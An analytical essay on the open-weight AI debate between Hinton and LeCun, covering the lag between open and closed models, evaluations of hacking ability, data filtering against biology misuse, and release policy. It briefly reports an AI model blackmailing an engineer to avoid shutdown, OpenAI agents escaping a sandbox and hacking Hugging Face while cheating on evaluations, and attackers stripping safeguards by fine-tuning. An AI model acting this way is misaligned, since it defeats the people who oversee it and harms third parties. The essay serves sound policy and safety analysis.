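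The joke targeted two of LeCun's arguments, that openness makes a technology safer and that the good side will have more of it. LeCun did not respond on either point and returned to discussing what AI is for.

His argument about safety is based on ordinary software. In Cannes he said that open development lets more people inspect the code and brings in a wider range of developers. If one of them spots a faulty line, someone can correct it, and everyone who installs the update is safer. At the UN he recalled that companies running websites in the 1990s had to buy proprietary machines and operating systems. In the early 2000s open source software on ordinary hardware replaced those products, and he expects the same to happen in AI.

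The main difficulty for LeCun here is Hinton's point that nobody can correct a neural network by editing a few lines, as a programmer corrects software. Weights contain no lines of code to read, and whether a model helps with a dangerous request depends on many of its billions of weights together, so a reader cannot point to the one that is wrong.

Outsiders can still learn a lot from a model they hold. They can run it as often as they like without the developer's permission, record how its internal units respond, and try training methods that might make it harder to misuse. Huang told Axios that outside researchers can expose a model's weaknesses and build defences against them. He is right, and the public has to rely much more on what the owner chooses to disclose when a model is closed.

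Correcting the fault is harder, because everyone who downloaded the old version still has it after the developer publishes a better one. Most users will gladly replace a model that gives bad medical advice, but people who want help designing a weapon will keep a model that provides it. LeCun has compared AI safety to the decades of engineering that made jet engines reliable enough for a twin-engined aircraft to cross the Pacific. During those decades, regulators could ground an aircraft when they found something wrong with it, but nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

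Huang added that a world with one model would have "one single point of attack". This is a good reason to want several models, but several closed models would also avoid that problem, and thousands of products fine-tuned from one popular open model might all share its flaws.

### Attackers and defenders

LeCun argues that misuse can be kept in check because the good guys will always have more resources than the bad guys and can use AI against them. Hinton said they had never resolved this because LeCun, when Hinton asked him, had counted Mark Zuckerberg among the good guys. Hinton disagreed, partly because Zuckerberg was "cozying up to Trump" and partly because of things that had happened at Meta.

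The anecdote appears in Apocrypha's *Geoffrey Hinton vs Yann LeCun* (2025), a video that splices together separate interviews with the two men. Its transcript attributes everything to Hinton, including an answer that is plainly LeCun's, since the speaker refers to Meta as "we". LeCun concedes that wider access to the technology raises the chance that people with bad intentions will use it. He then lists countermeasures, such as watermarks on AI-generated material and Meta's systems for detecting false accounts. He says AI has made it possible to find hate speech in every language, which nobody could do five years earlier. He calls the contest in cybersecurity "a cat and mouse game".

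So the two men agree that open weights help some bad actors, and they differ about whether defenders can keep up. The answer probably varies with the kind of attack. Suppose that each serious attempt has a chance $p$ of getting past the defences and that attackers make $n$ independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ = 0.001 and $n$ = 1,000, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. If richer defenders make $p$ ten times smaller, the chance drops to about 10%, but if open weights also lead to ten times as many attempts, it returns to 63%. These numbers are illustrative. For fraud or ordinary hacking, holding attackers to one success in a thousand attempts would be an excellent result, and LeCun's confidence in the better-resourced side seems reasonable, but a single success with a contagious virus may be enough for a disaster.

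Hinton's question about Zuckerberg is also a serious objection, because resources protect the public only if their owners spend them on protection. In the same video, Hinton says that technology leaders choose short-term profits over the future of humanity. Some countermeasures that everyone could agree on go unused. *Are we creating alien beings?* (Digital Watch, 2025) reports that in July 2025 Hinton called for companies that make biological sequences to order to check that they are not producing something dangerous, and noted that this was not happening.

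The objection also applies to Hinton's plan to have benevolent AIs control malicious ones, because the plan needs the people with the most resources to be good, or at least to behave as if they were. His advantage over LeCun is that he would try to keep the attackers' models weaker. Astral Codex Ten put the lead of the best closed models over the best open ones at about six months in 2026, which gives defenders a little time to prepare.

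### How capable the models are

LeCun has consistently said that people exaggerate what language models can do. In 2023 he thought concern about their dangers was overblown, and in 2024 he told AsianFin that AI was "not that dangerous". In July 2025 the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who had spoken to LeCun the day before, relayed to Hinton LeCun's argument that language models have no internal picture of how the world works, learn mostly from text and cannot plan. "Well, it's improving on all those fronts," Hinton replied, according to Digital Watch. He added that the models were already very good at persuading people, and cited one that had decided to blackmail an engineer who was about to turn it off.

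By June 2026 LeCun accepted that language models were smart in two areas, coding and mathematics, where he told the UN they could "invent new things a little bit". A computer can check automatically whether a program runs or a proof is correct, so a model can improve by trial and error. In other areas, he said, the models mostly store knowledge and repeat it at the right moment. He still thought that many people overstated the danger of cyberattacks and of recipes for biological weapons.

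The exception is a problem for LeCun's argument because it covers hacking. Breaking into a computer is largely a matter of code, and an attacker can find out at once whether an attempt has worked, which is the property LeCun thinks lets models become good at something. A month after his speech, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face on their own. In August, Astral Codex Ten described AI as very good and "maybe superhuman" at hacking, and reported that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. His "a little bit" for mathematics was also out of date by the autumn, when models were solving famous open problems. His doubts hold up better for biology, where somebody still has to do the laboratory work and experiments are slow.

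In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun blamed the companies for the year's incidents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents were "totally preventable". He may well be right about OpenAI. But this kind of prevention depends on whoever runs the model, and when a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it, including someone who wants it to attack other people's computers.

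LeCun would support openness even for powerful models. AsianFin asked him in 2024 whether he would still insist on open source once AI became powerful enough to affect humanity, and he said yes. Proof that open-weight models had become dangerous would change his mind only if he also came to think the danger worse than leaving AI to a few companies.

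## The evidence on the points in dispute

In 2025 and 2026, researchers and government testers measured some of the facts that Hinton and LeCun dispute. The two also disagree about whether AI controlled by a few companies would be worse than AI in the hands of criminals, which no measurement can settle.

### Whether frontier models are still scarce

When a developer has kept a frontier model closed, criminals and terrorists have only had to wait a few months for another developer to release the weights of one as good. Hinton's case assumes they can't get such a model unless its own developer releases it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open-weight model's score on a combined benchmark and counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached it. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek's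 R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. The gap has gone up and down without a clear trend.

K3 still came as a shock, because many Americans had believed the gap was bigger. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. In April the US government's testing centre, CAISI, had estimated that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Then K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, scored 57 on the index kept by the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026). The two best closed models scored 60 and 59, and the next open model scored 51, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Interconnects'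 *Kimi K3* estimated that the gap, previously six to nine months, had shrunk to perhaps three to five.

Moonshot published the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, when it was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because a model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it.

These figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, which predates K3, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to 10 months on tests with private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to the tests they can see. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

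The gap is wider for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in the summer of 2026, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* followed in July, four days before Moonshot was due to release K3's weights. One test was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately included a route through it. In the other test, K3 had to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that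 runs web pages' code in Chrome. It never gained the ability to run code of its own choosing, which the best closed models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

In May, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by four months overall. In October, its *Open-weight models* estimated that the best open model was still six to seven months behind on hacking.

The earlier estimate that a small group would wait about 40 months assumed that nobody would give away an equivalent model. Because Chinese companies do, the wait is more like three to seven months. That supports Jensen Huang's claim that one company achieves little by holding back, at least for general ability. It doesn't show that Hinton was wrong to object, because the releases he objected to are what made the models less scarce. The most dangerous hacking ability was also still scarce in the summer of 2026.

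Getting the weights is also easier than running them. K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion weights take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. 问舟 (2026) observed in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, that a model this size is far beyond a home computer. A lone fanatic would have to rent machines, but renting them is a much lower barrier than training the model.

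### Whether safeguards survive release

People who have a model's weights can remove the refusals its developer trained into it. A developer might do better by never teaching the model dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Before training, a program searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. It kept documents with fewer than two such terms, which made up more than 90% of the total. The strictest version of the filter removed all the others. A gentler version, used in the last phase of training, passed them to a small language model, which kept those it classified as harmless. This two-stage filter took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

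The researchers tested what the models had learned with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard test, so they removed the questions that other models could answer without reading them. On a harder version, which hid the list of answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, though their general knowledge was intact.

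Next the researchers attacked their own models, training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted the attack throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps, often fewer. The team also trained the models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, as a business might adapt a model to its own documents. This quickly undid the best rival safeguard, which suppresses knowledge after training, but did not affect the filtered models.

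The protection has a major weakness. A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool, and every defence failed when the researchers both supplied such information and trained the model further. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a text can also read it, so the model may add little. That seems less true of a beginner who wouldn't understand the text without help.

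Ten thousand steps is also not very many. Someone able to run 100 could probably run thousands more at little extra cost, and the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. The researchers think the main obstacle would be getting good training material, since the harmless set they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make. Hinton's imaginary cult, with its few million dollars, could afford that, though it would also need experts to write the material. The models tested were small and weak for their size, and a frontier model might work out from general principles what the filter had removed.

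Hacking looks harder to filter than biology because much of it is ordinary programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot instead measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights. When other developers have suppressed an ability late in training, further training has usually brought it back. Everyone who downloaded the earlier K3 also still has it.

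Hinton is therefore right about the safeguards companies have mostly relied on. In biology, some evidence supports LeCun's confidence that engineers can make AI safer, but only for models whose developers filter the training data.

### Whether open weights add harm

A model that gives dangerous help may still add little danger if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Marginal risk is the difference a release makes:

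$$M = R(\text{existing tools and the new weights}) - R(\text{existing tools}),$$

where $R$ is the harm to be expected from the tools in brackets. The result depends heavily on what "existing tools" includes.

An attacker with a foothold in a small company's network may want to take it over. If the best model they can use is GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 steps on the simulated network, K3 takes them six steps further. If they can already use one of the best closed models, which averaged 28.5 steps, K3 doesn't add to their ability, though it does let them work without a company being able to monitor them. But UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' safeguards for the test, so the comparison with those models is fair only if the attacker can get past the safeguards too. For most attackers, the true baseline probably lies somewhere between GLM-5.2 and the best closed models.

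In 2024, the American government judged open weights by how much they add to the risks from closed models and other technology. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, took this approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published that July. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed.

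Companies now apply the same test to their own models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how the American start-up decided to release its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions that comply with harmful requests to see what help an attacker could get from them. These versions were no more useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks than open models already available, so the company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

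OpenAI had used similar reasoning for its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that the standard is a moving target and that OpenAI applied it without outside oversight. A little algebra supports them. If $R_k$ is the total risk after release $k$, then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} (R_k - R_{k-1}) = R_n - R_0.$$

Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge a single release, but somebody also has to track the total risk. Each release can add little enough risk to be approved while the total becomes very large.

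Attackers have also misused closed models. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude, a closed model, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, it emerged in September 2026 that someone had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work.

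There is better evidence that attackers could easily get open models without safeguards than that they use them. Özcan and colleagues noted that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models with their safeguards deliberately removed, and that removing them takes little expertise or money. Neither fact shows how often attackers use such models.

Attackers can clearly use closed models too, which supports LeCun's argument. But Anthropic could disclose its case only because it could see how its customers used Claude, and once it understood the attack, it closed the attackers' accounts and warned the victims. If the same group had run an open model on its own machines, there might have been no disclosure. The public record therefore probably understates the misuse of open models by an unknown amount.

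Open models may already make a difference on price. At the prices their developers advertised, one long run on the simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, though each would be less likely to succeed.

### Whether open weights help defenders

LeCun expects defenders to win because they have more resources. The best-known example of an open model helping defenders followed an attack by closed models. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat on OpenAI's internal evaluations, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face then announced that it had used a Chinese AI model to work out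 what had happened, Sebastian Mallaby said on the CFR podcast episode *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. His guest Jordan Schneider said the company had at first suspected the Chinese and called the FBI.

Open models suit this kind of work because an investigator can keep the evidence of a break-in away from outside suppliers, which in this case might have included OpenAI. But this is only one case, and a closed model might have done the job as well.

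Thinking Machines notes that the winners of a US government contest to find and repair software flaws had fine-tuned a model for the task, and that researchers learned how shallow models' trained refusals are by studying open weights directly.

In their letter supporting open weights that July, technology companies went further and argued that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Dario Amodei replied that the opposite was at least as likely. An October result from Epoch AI supports his view. Software makers often publish the code that repairs a flaw before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn such repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A defender with the same model may find the flaw just as quickly, but then has to get the repair onto millions of machines.

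Defenders gain most when they get a strong model first. In 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to its hacking model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their systems. A company that publishes a model's weights on the first day gives attackers and defenders access at the same time. The evidence supports the claim that open weights help defenders, but not LeCun's stronger claim that defenders will keep the advantage.

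### Positions in between

Thinking Machines proposes a staged release that would keep defenders' head start and could still end with the weights being published. A few defenders get monitored access first. Vetted users can then fine-tune the model on the company's own servers, and selected researchers can examine the weights. The public gets monitored access before the company decides whether to publish the weights. Each stage depends on what the company learned from the one before, so a model might never reach the last. The plan suits the company's business, because it sells fine-tuning on its own servers. The company admits that it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage.

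The stages also need to last long enough for defenders to use them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model as a service in October and promised the weights by 4 November, less than two weeks later. This is a form of staged release. Outside testers can publish a first assessment in that time, as they did with K3, but few organisations can repair all their software that quickly.

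Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a research group, want common standards in place of each company's judgement. They propose tiers in which more capable models must meet stricter conditions before release, and developers might give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. Meta restricted access to its first LLaMA weights in a similar way, and they leaked. The tiers would be more useful for deciding which weights to publish at all.

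Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is neutral on open weights, partly for tactical reasons. He doubts that they can last, but thinks that campaigning against them now would fail and use up all the political capital of people worried about AI. He also sees the appeal of an AI that its user really owns. He answers the fear of engineered viruses by arguing that terrorists have been bad at biology. The median attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks killed no one. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack that killed one or two people would provoke a ban before a large one became possible.

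Alexander acknowledges that the argument's weakness is that biological attacks are rare and AI is improving fast. If attempts are years apart, AI could go from making an attack twice as deadly to making it a thousand times as deadly between one attempt and the next. He thinks it more likely that AI would make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking would alarm governments first in any case. That is plausible, but it is a guess about the order of events, and a wrong guess could do great harm.

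### The proposal to ban Chinese models

After K3 appeared, the Trump administration reportedly considered banning Chinese open models to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect the American lead. Nearly all of the industry objected. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing". An executive at Replit, which builds its services on other companies' models, said that a ban would "create an awful precedent" and that Chinese competition kept prices down. Forlini noted that nearly everyone who spoke up had a commercial reason to oppose a ban. Amodei also opposed a ban because he considered it protectionist and ineffective. He preferred to limit chip exports to China, stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and require stronger safety tests for all models, open or closed.

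According to Astral Codex Ten, by August parts of the administration leaned against open weights but had not asked for a full ban. There appears to have been no ban by early December. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Moonshot released K3's weights under its own licence. In November, Moonshot put the weights of K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, an American company's website. A ban could have made American businesses stop using the models, but it could not have recalled copies already downloaded, and criminals were the users least likely to obey it.
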